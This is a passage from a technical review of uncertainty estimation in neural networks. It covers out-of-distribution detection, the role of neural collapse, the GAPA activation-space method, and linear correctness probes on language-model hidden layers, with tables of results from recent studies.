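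The method avoids retraining the network but still requires an uncertainty module. This module consists of a projection, a density model and a new classifier, which must be fitted to the hidden features using labelled training images. With 10 classes and 128 features, the density model and classifier have about 85,000 parameters, a tiny number compared with the network's. With 1,000 classes they would have about 8.5 million. The method is therefore useful to an engineer who has a trained network and lacks the resources to retrain it.

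### When collapse helps detection

In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) tested several layers of a VGG-17 trained on 100 ImageNet classes on four collections of unfamiliar images. Layers with stronger collapse detected unfamiliar images better (correlation 0.77) but gave worse features for learning new classes. The detection result contradicts the layer rule's assumption that collapse is bad for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

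They then built a network with both kinds of layer. In the main body, an extra training term prevents collapse by pushing each example's features away from those of its nearest neighbour. Two layers above the main body have fixed weights that force collapse. The table compares these two parts of a VGG-17 with an ordinary VGG-17. Detection error is the share of unfamiliar images that pass as familiar when the threshold accepts 95% of the familiar ones. Transfer error is the error of probes trained on new classes.

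| Part of the network | Detection error (%) | Transfer error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VGG-17 | 94.9 | 49.5 |
| Main body, collapse prevented | 87.6 | 41.9 |
| Top layers, collapse forced | 65.1 | 66.4 |

The detection error is still high, and the method requires training the network from the start. But on these tests the most collapsed features detected unfamiliar images best.

Both findings can hold because neural collapse tightens the clusters of familiar inputs, while feature collapse moves unfamiliar inputs into those clusters. Suppose cats are centered at 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a mouse is at 2.5, three standard deviations away. If training reduces the cats' standard deviation to 0.1 without moving the mouse, the mouse is 15 standard deviations away and much easier to detect. If training also moves the mouse to 1.1, it is only one standard deviation away and too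 close to detect. Detection therefore depends on whether unfamiliar inputs move too, which NC1 can't show because it is computed only from familiar ones.

The studies also score familiarity differently. Harun and colleagues used the energy score, which is computed from a classifier's raw scores, while Jimenez and Katzfuss used density. A tight class may suit one score more than the other. The 0.2 cutoff doesn't carry over either, because Harun and colleagues define NC1 differently. Their main body has a value of 2.175, but the cutoff is on a scale that ends at 1.

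*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 detection scores and found that the best one depends on the network and on how unfamiliar the images are. For convolutional networks, detection scores based on raw class scores worked best on images close to the training data, while those that compare features with class weights or decision boundaries became more competitive on images further away. For fine-tuned vision transformers, the leading detection scores mostly measured the error in reconstructing the features from a small set of directions.

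The degree of collapse was related to which scores did well, so Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used it to choose scores in advance. They trained a predictor on eight collapse measurements from VGG-13 networks and applied it to ResNet-18 networks. Compared with always using the strongest single score, its shortlists cut the average shortfall from the best possible choice by 55% to 80%. On ImageNet models and fine-tuned transformers, however, a random shortlist of the same size did about as well.

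The benchmark does not test earlier layers directly, because all its feature-based scores use the last hidden layer. Projecting that layer's features onto their main directions improved the Mahalanobis distance, a relative of DDU's density, in 50 of 64 comparisons on convolutional networks. Some of the skip connection's gain on VGG-16 may therefore come from the projection.

### Adding uncertainty without changing the answer

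Jimenez and Katzfuss replace the network's answer with a new one. Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks*, keep the answer and attach a variance to the calculation inside the network. Their method, GAPA, works on the activation function $\phi$, the simple bend that a layer applies to each number after its weights. They replace $\phi$ with a Gaussian process that has $\phi$ as its starting guess, and they run training inputs through the network to store examples $\tilde{Z}$ of what normally enters the bend. The mean of the Gaussian process at a new point $z$ is

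$$\mu(z) = \phi(z) + A(z)\bigl(\tilde{Y} - \phi(\tilde{Z})\bigr),$$

where $A(z)$ holds weights that depend on how close $z$ is to the stored points, and $\tilde{Y}$ holds the outputs at those points. The outputs are $\phi(\tilde{Z})$ by definition, so the bracket is zero and the mean is exactly $\phi(z)$. The variance is not zero, and it grows as $z$ moves away from the stored points.

The remaining layers pass this variance on to the output. If two units each have a variance of 1 and the next layer weights them by 2 and −1, the result has a variance of 4 + 1 = 5. An activation function multiplies the variance by the square of its local slope. The calculation takes one pass and needs no labels. To keep it fast, Bergna and colleagues compress the stored points into cluster centres and use only the 50 nearest.

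On a small network for handwritten digits, GAPA raised the AUROC for detecting images of clothes from 0.919 to 0.963. It changed no predicted class, so accuracy stayed at 97.8%, but the ECE rose from 0.005 to 0.016 because averaging changed the probabilities. The network was already well calibrated, and the added variance probably made it underconfident. On a ResNet-44 trained on CIFAR-10, GAPA raised the AUROC for detecting images of house numbers from 0.885 to 0.931 and lowered the NLL from 0.275 to 0.230, though several competing Bayesian methods had a lower NLL. Neither comparison includes a temperature-scaled network.

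Bergna and colleagues also attached GAPA to the language model LLaMA-3.2-3B. They took the stored points from Wikipedia text and tested whether GAPA could separate other Wikipedia text from ordinary web pages. With about 1,000 stored points or more, GAPA did better than the best possible temperature, which they had chosen on the test data to make the comparison harder for GAPA. Later layers gave better results, and performance dropped noticeably in the middle of the network. This doesn't fit the idea that a layer well before the end is the best place to look for unfamiliar inputs, at least in a language model. As they acknowledge, the web pages were probably not unfamiliar to the model itself, so the test shows that GAPA can detect a difference from the stored text. It doesn't show whether the model is more likely to be wrong.

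The main cost is memory. With vectors of 3,072 numbers, 100,000 stored points take up 307 million numbers for each layer.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

Someone who uses a network on damaged or unusual images needs to know which answers are wrong, and how familiar an image is to the network may be a poor guide to this. Postels and colleagues tested several single-pass methods on corrupted CIFAR images and on pixel-by-pixel classification of driving-simulator scenes with lower sun and heavier rain than in training. They used the AUROC to measure how well each method separated right answers from wrong ones, which is a test of ranking, although they call it calibration.

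| Source of uncertainty | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted CIFAR-100 | Driving scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.854 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.853 |
| DDU density | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.467 |

DDU's density was worse than the ordinary network's softmax entropy on all three tests, and on the driving scenes it ranked errors slightly worse than chance. SNGP did better than softmax entropy on the corrupted images. Postels and colleagues write that SNGP was consistently better, but in their table it is marginally worse on the driving scenes.

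They explain the difference by saying that SNGP takes its uncertainty from its own predictions, while the density depends on everything in the features, including much that doesn't affect whether the answer is right. A photograph of a cat in heavy snow may look unlike any training photograph and still clearly show a cat. The blurred animal at the start of this section had a fairly high density but an even chance of being misclassified.

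Mukhoti and colleagues would not use the density this way. Their method, DDU, uses it only to decide whether an input is too unfamiliar to trust, and uses softmax entropy to measure uncertainty about the rest. In their experiments, the density was better than softmax entropy and SNGP at separating corrupted CIFAR-10 images from clean ones. The two sets of results are compatible, because a score can detect that an image is damaged without indicating whether the network will misclassify it. Paplhám and colleagues also found that performance on OOD detection and regret can differ in this way.

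Postels and colleagues did not test hidden layers before the last one, and Jimenez and Katzfuss did not test whether their density ranks errors under shift. An earlier layer keeps more information irrelevant to the answer, which is why one would choose it to detect a mouse. That extra information may make its density less useful than the last layer's for ranking errors.

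## Probes that estimate whether a language model is right

A score designed to spot unfamiliar inputs can be poor at ranking errors, so some researchers train a readout on the errors themselves. A correctness probe is a small classifier that takes the features of one hidden layer and predicts whether the model's answer is right. It does not predict the answer. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, uses the form

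$$P(\text{right}) = \sigma(w \cdot h_\ell + b), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}},$$

where $h_\ell$ is the vector of layer $\ell$ at the last token and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. This is called logistic regression. To fit $w$ and $b$, one asks the model many questions, saves the vectors and marks each answer right or wrong. There are only two outcomes however many answers are possible, so the probe also works for free-form answers.

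### What a probe competes with

The alternative that needs the least compute is the probability the model gives its own answer. For a written answer, this probability depends on the wording as well as the facts. A model that almost always names Canberra as the capital of Australia may still divide its probability between "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra".

Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, asked the models themselves whether a proposed answer was true and used the probability of a "true" reply, known as P(True), as the estimate. They also trained models to predict whether they could answer a question correctly. Chat models can state their confidence as a percentage, but it is often too high.

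Another option is to sample several answers and measure how much they differ in meaning. Suppose a model answers the question about Australia ten times, and six answers mean Sydney and four mean Canberra. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups:

$$-0.6 \ln 0.6 - 0.4 \ln 0.4 = 0.67.$$

If all ten answers mean Sydney, the semantic entropy is zero even though every answer is wrong. Computing semantic entropy also takes ten generations and a second model to compare their meanings. Kossen and colleagues (2024) introduced semantic entropy probes, which avoid this extra computation by predicting semantic entropy from a hidden layer in a single pass. The training targets come from sampling, so no one has to mark the answers. But Cho, Wu and colleagues point out in *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) that these probes still measure uncertainty, not correctness.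 They would therefore also fail to flag the confident answer "Sydney".

Cho and colleagues tested correctness probes on 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion weights. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, the probes' AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.97, far better than that of P(True) and semantic entropy. Misconceptions are errors that a model makes confidently, and measures of uncertainty are weakest at detecting confident errors. On ordinary questions, the methods performed equally well. However, the probes judged right and wrong answers supplied by the dataset, not answers the models wrote.

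In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) asked three models to forecast news events, such as where a court hearing would take place, and compared probes with the models' stated confidence in their own answers.

| Model | Probe AUROC | Stated AUROC | Probe ECE | Stated ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
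| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

For the Eternis model, which its developers trained for forecasting, the probe ranked answers no better than stated confidence but halved the ECE. In GLM-4.7-Flash, the reasoning text often contained a draft of the answer. Among the 423 forecasts without such a draft, the probe's advantage in AUROC was 0.055, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.111.

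The ECE comparison gives the probe an advantage, because the probe was trained on thousands of marked answers and the stated confidence was not corrected. Marked answers can also be used to correct stated confidence, as Sarfati and colleagues did in a separate test on competition mathematics, with a model trained to state calibrated confidence. The probe had the better AUROC, 0.929 against 0.865 for the best alternative, but the corrected stated confidence had the lower ECE, 0.125 against 0.143.

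### Which layer to use

Sarfati and colleagues fitted probes at all 36 layers of the Eternis model and found the signal strongest in layers 19 to 24. Cho and colleagues found that the best layer was between 46% and 75% of the way through every model with at least a billion weights, but was the last layer in the smaller GPT-2 models. Kale tested every eighth layer of five open models and found that ECE was mostly lowest at layers 16 to 24 and that calibration was often worse near the end.

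In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested six models on general-knowledge questions and MMLU. They applied the logit lens at each layer and recorded measures such as the entropy of the prediction and the rank of the token the model finally chose. They then trained a random forest, a classifier that averages many decision trees, to predict from these measures whether the model's answer was correct. In all six models, the AUROC was higher with the measures from all the non-final layers than with those from the final layer alone.

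That comparison is between many layers and one, so it does not show that any single hidden layer beats the last. The final layer's entropy was among the most informative features. When Liu and colleagues instead trained classifiers on the raw hidden vector of one layer, AUROC rose with depth. For two of the six models, even the best layer did worse on the general-knowledge questions than the model's stated confidence. For LLaMA-3-8B, the AUROC was 0.65 for the hidden vector and 0.78 for stated confidence.

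They used the vector at the first token of the answer, while Kale used the last token of a prompt asking for confidence. This may be one reason the best layer differs. A probe's layer therefore has to be chosen on held-out questions, for the same model and token position.

### Combining the tokens, and the size of the probe

A long answer has one vector for each token, and a probe can use them all. Let $X$ be a table with $N$ rows, one per token, and $D$ columns. Sarfati and colleagues compared three ways to condense it:

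$$\phi_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} x_i, \qquad \phi_{\text{attention}} = X^\top \text{softmax}(Xq), \qquad \phi_{\text{covariance}} = \frac{1}{N}(XL)^\top (XR).$$

Mean pooling weights every token equally. Attention pooling learns a vector $q$ and gives more weight to tokens whose hidden vectors point in its direction, so one informative phrase can dominate the result. Covariance pooling learns two projections, $L$ and $R$, that each reduce a token to $k$ numbers, and records which numbers from the two projections tend to be large together. All three then apply a linear readout.

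Attention probes ranked answers well but were persistently overconfident. Covariance probes ranked them about as well and were much better calibrated, so Sarfati and colleagues chose one at layer 21 for the Eternis model. The probe in the table for GLM-4.7-Flash used mean pooling instead.

With vectors of 4,096 numbers and $k = 64$, a covariance-pooling probe has about 528,000 weights to fit, compared with about 4,100 for mean pooling. The covariance probe's good calibration seems to contradict Kale, who found that larger probes were much worse calibrated. The table gives Kale's ECEs for probes applied after the model had answered, averaged over five models.

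| Probe | Factual questions | Logic | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.104 | 0.153 | 0.224 |
| Neural network, one layer | 0.331 | 0.451 | 0.481 |
| Neural network, two layers | 0.392 | 0.401 | 0.478 |

Kale fitted these probes on only 600 examples per subject, which the neural networks had probably memorised. About half the answers in such a set are right, and a probe that is always certain but right only 55% of the time has an ECE of 0.45. Sarfati and colleagues fitted the Eternis probes on answers to roughly 50,000 questions and kept the version with the lowest loss on held-out questions, which limits overconfidence. Kale reports no results with temperature scaling, which might remove much of the neural networks' calibration error.

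Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view of probe size in *From Signals to Transfer*, a controlled comparison of 19 kinds of features on seven question sets. Neural network probes helped with weak features but added little with good ones such as hidden vectors, and they generally did worse than linear probes on new datasets.

### Whether the model "knows"

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue that a model has information about when it is likely to be wrong but fails to express it. They put each question 50 times to models with 7 to 8 billion weights and recorded the share of right answers. A linear probe on a hidden layer of Qwen2.5-7B predicted this share with a correlation of 0.80. A second probe predicted the model's stated confidence. The weights of the two probes were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity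 below 0.04, and they conclude that the model represents accuracy and stated confidence along separate directions.

Orthogonal weights don't mean that two probes measure unrelated things. If two features always rise and fall together, a probe that uses only one and a probe that uses only the other have orthogonal weights but rank examples the same way. Miao and Ungar also compared sets of ten directions for each quantity and found them about as far apart as random sets. This is better evidence, but it still concerns weights rather than predictions.

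An accuracy probe that uses only the prompt, before the model has written anything, can't detect which of the model's answers are wrong. If the model gets a question right in 25 of 50 attempts, the probe gives all 50 the same score. That score estimates how hard the question is for the model.

A probe can have a high AUROC by detecting which questions are hard. Suppose a model writes ten programs for an easy problem, nine of them right, and ten for a hard problem, one of them right. A probe that only distinguishes the two problems has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 programs, but 0.5 within either problem. The probe would help someone decide which problem to send to a larger model, but not which program to use for a given problem.

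Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, tested probes and other predictors of correctness on programs written by two language models. The predictors still worked when moved from one programming benchmark to another, largely because they identified problems on which the model tends to fail. They had limited ability to rank programs written for the same problem.

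The same caution applies to the forecasting model. Sarfati and colleagues found an AUROC of about 0.76 at the end of the prompt, before the model began to reason, and 0.756 for the probe they chose near the end of the reasoning. All ten forecasts for a question share the same features at the end of the prompt, so the 0.76 can reflect only differences between questions. One such difference was whether the news articles supplied with a question mentioned the right answer. The model was right 86% to 94% of the time when they did, compared with 26% to 33% otherwise. It was right 37% of the time overall, so perhaps one question in nine had articles that mentioned the right answer. A score based only on this difference would have an AUROC of about 0.63.

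*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares a hidden-layer probe with classifiers that use only features of the prompt, such as the question's category. Over all questions, the probe was 2.4 percentage points more accurate at predicting correctness. Within two categories, the differences were +3.0 and −2.5 points, which is no clear gain. The probe was more useful for predicting whether the model would refuse to answer or make something up, beating a classifier based on the words of the prompt by 7.4 points. The paper's explanation is that the model itself determines whether it refuses, so its hidden layers must contain that information, while correctness also depends on facts about the world that the model may not represent.

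### Comparing answers to the same question

A fairer test of whether a probe detects errors compares a right and a wrong answer to the same question, so that difficulty is the same for both. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, did this with a small model that runs its 48 layers four times for each token. The questions were artificial logic puzzles, and the probe used the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated an answer.

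Across the first set of questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the token probabilities. On a second set of 1,164 harder questions, Kirin also tested facts related to each question's difficulty, such as the number of steps in the proof. Across these questions, the facts and token probabilities together had an AUROC of 0.681, about the same as the 0.683 for the hidden layers alone. Combining all three gave 0.734, a gain of 0.053 with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109.

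In 73 pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe gave the right answer the higher score 74% of the time, compared with 52% for the token probabilities and question facts. Question difficulty can't explain this, because it is the same for both answers in a pair. But a simple classifier that counted the words in the same 48 tokens reached 75%, so the signal was also in the visible text. Much of the signal seemed to concern how early the answer appeared. In 78% of all 237 pairs, the wrong answer came earlier in the text than the right one, and the probe succeeded in 76% of these pairs but in only 52% of the others.

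The result did not clearly extend beyond the puzzles. On school mathematics problems, the probe picked the right answer in 53% of pairs, which is consistent with chance. For a related version of the model, the figure on the puzzles was 57%, which was also too uncertain to distinguish from chance.

Each question in TruthfulQA comes with right and wrong answers, which is another control for difficulty, so the high AUROCs of Cho and colleagues can't come from recognising hard questions. But the same person may write true and false answers in different styles, and a probe could learn the style. Cho and colleagues checked answer length and found that it did not explain the result.

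They also tested whether the signal affects the model's output by adding the probe's direction to the hidden vectors. This changed the rate of false answers by 9.1 percentage points in Qwen2-7B, which suggests that the output depends on this direction. Kirin's attempts to improve a model's answers in a similar way all failed. Campos and colleagues note that even a direction that changes the output need not be the one the model normally uses.

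Miao and Ungar corrected a model's stated confidence by changing its hidden vectors on each question until the stated confidence matched their probe's estimate. On mathematics problems, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5-7B. The improvement shows that the probe's estimates are good, but one could show those estimates to the user without changing the hidden vectors.

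### Moving a probe to new subjects

A probe fitted on one subject often fails on another. When Cho and colleagues trained probes on one dataset and tested them on another, the AUROC was between 0.39 and 0.66, so the worst probes did worse than guessing. Training one probe on several datasets raised the AUROC to between 0.73 and 0.91 for chat models with at least a billion weights, so one direction can work for several kinds of question if the training data are varied enough.

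Probes transfer more easily between similar datasets. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes generalise reasonably well to new datasets in the same subject, especially mathematics, but not consistently to other subjects. Kale found the same for predictors trained on factual questions, logic or mathematics. Srey and colleagues found that performance clearly dropped on new datasets, and dropped more when the type of task changed, for example from short answers to multiple choice. Raw hidden vectors were the best features on familiar data but lost much of their advantage on new data, while more compressed features, such as the variation in the hidden vectors across layers and tokens, kept more of their performance.

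Campos and colleagues looked for features that still work when the programming language changes. They asked a model whether a program was correct and predicted whether its verdict could be trusted. To find a small part of the hidden vector that controls the verdict, they copied candidate parts from one program's run into another's and checked whether the verdict changed too. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, a probe on this part beat the probability of the verdict by 0.11 in AUROC on the training language and by 0.09 on other languages. The advantage did not hold consistently for gpt-oss-20b or when the benchmark changed.

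A probe can become poorly calibrated on new data even if it still ranks answers well. *Shared Doubt* (2026), which transfers probes between human languages, found that calibration carries over best when the model is about equally accurate in both languages. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time in English and 40% of the time in Japanese. If a probe fitted on English answers still has an average confidence of 0.70 on Japanese answers, its ECE in Japanese is at least 0.30, even if it ranks those answers perfectly.

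If only the share of right answers has changed, one can repair the probe by adjusting $b$. The odds of a right answer were 0.7/0.3 and are now 0.4/0.6, so $b$ should fall by

$$\ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} - \ln\frac{0.4}{0.6} = 1.25.$$

Changing $b$ requires only enough marked Japanese answers to estimate the new accuracy, and with 100 answers the standard error is about 5 percentage points. If the probe also ranks the answers worse, changing $b$ won't improve the ranking.

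In the forecasting study, the Eternis probe's ECE rose from 0.044 on familiar questions to 0.064 on sports questions and 0.140 on questions from the broadcaster Al Jazeera. Stated confidence had a higher ECE than the probe on the sports and Al Jazeera questions, at 0.089 and 0.178, but the gap was smaller there (0.025 and 0.038) than on familiar questions (0.049). The probe's ECE on Al Jazeera questions was also higher than the ECE of stated confidence on familiar questions.

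### What labels a probe needs

The labels record whether this particular model answered correctly, so a new version of the model may need new labels. Srey and colleagues found that adding more marked answers brought only modest gains after about 128 to 256. Cho and colleagues applied the nearest-mean rule to right and wrong answers from GPT-2 and got an AUROC of 0.69 with 25 answers. That was 90% of the AUROC they got with the full data, which was only about 0.76.

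A probe that uses the model's vectors after it has answered is more accurate than one that uses only the question. To make better use of the labels, Kale trains a question-only predictor to match the confidence of the after-answer probe. On factual questions, this raised the predictor's AUROC from 0.696 to 0.731, compared with 0.756 for the after-answer probe. It also avoids writing an answer first, which multiplies the computation needed for a confidence estimate by 2.2 to 2.5.

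Kale reports that this method beats an ordinary question-only probe with as few as 25 labelled examples. However, the method needs more labels than that, because the after-answer probe that supplies its targets was trained on the full training set.

The quality of the labels also matters. In tests by Srey and colleagues, probes did better when trained on labels from a language model acting as judge than on labels based on word overlap with a reference answer. Kirin found that many apparent errors on school mathematics problems were answers cut off by a length limit. With a limit of 224 tokens, 60.6% of answers counted as right. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that could be marked were right. A probe trained on the answers from the 224-token limit would have learned partly to recognise long solutions.

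Marked answers also have to be split into training and test sets by question, because a probe that sees the same question in both can memorize which questions are hard. The share of right answers in the data should match actual use. Kale balanced the datasets so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65%, and a probe calibrated on such data would be miscalibrated for a model that is right 95% of the time.

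### When a probe is itself an uncertainty module

A correctness probe is a purpose-built uncertainty module because it is added to a model to estimate the model's uncertainty. So is a semantic entropy probe, although its labels come from sampling. The logit lens is not one, because its confidence comes from the model's own output matrix and a calculation that also gives an answer. A linear probe that predicts the answer is a borderline case, because it is meant to give answers but its probabilities can also serve as confidence.

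Adding a correctness probe is a smaller change than retraining a network for uncertainty. The probe leaves the model's answers unchanged, and one that reads a single vector of 4,096 numbers has only 4,097 parameters. Once the model has computed its hidden layers, running the probe takes almost no extra compute. Most of the work is in marking answers as right or wrong, and more must be marked when the model or the subject changes.

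Srey and colleagues trained probes on seven sets of short questions and tested them, without new labels, on factual claims in longer texts about people, cities, films and other subjects. Overall, the probes were competitive with semantic entropy from five sampled answers, but needed only one. They were among the best methods for Qwen3-8B, but for Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B, methods that need no training were often as good or better. On some subjects, the probes performed close to chance.

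Probes also need access to the hidden layers, which companies don't offer for many commercial models, so Kale could test GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only by asking for their confidence. Srey and colleagues suggest passing the commercial model's text through an open model and probing the open model instead. This probe can estimate whether a claim looks false, but it has no information about how the commercial model produced the claim.
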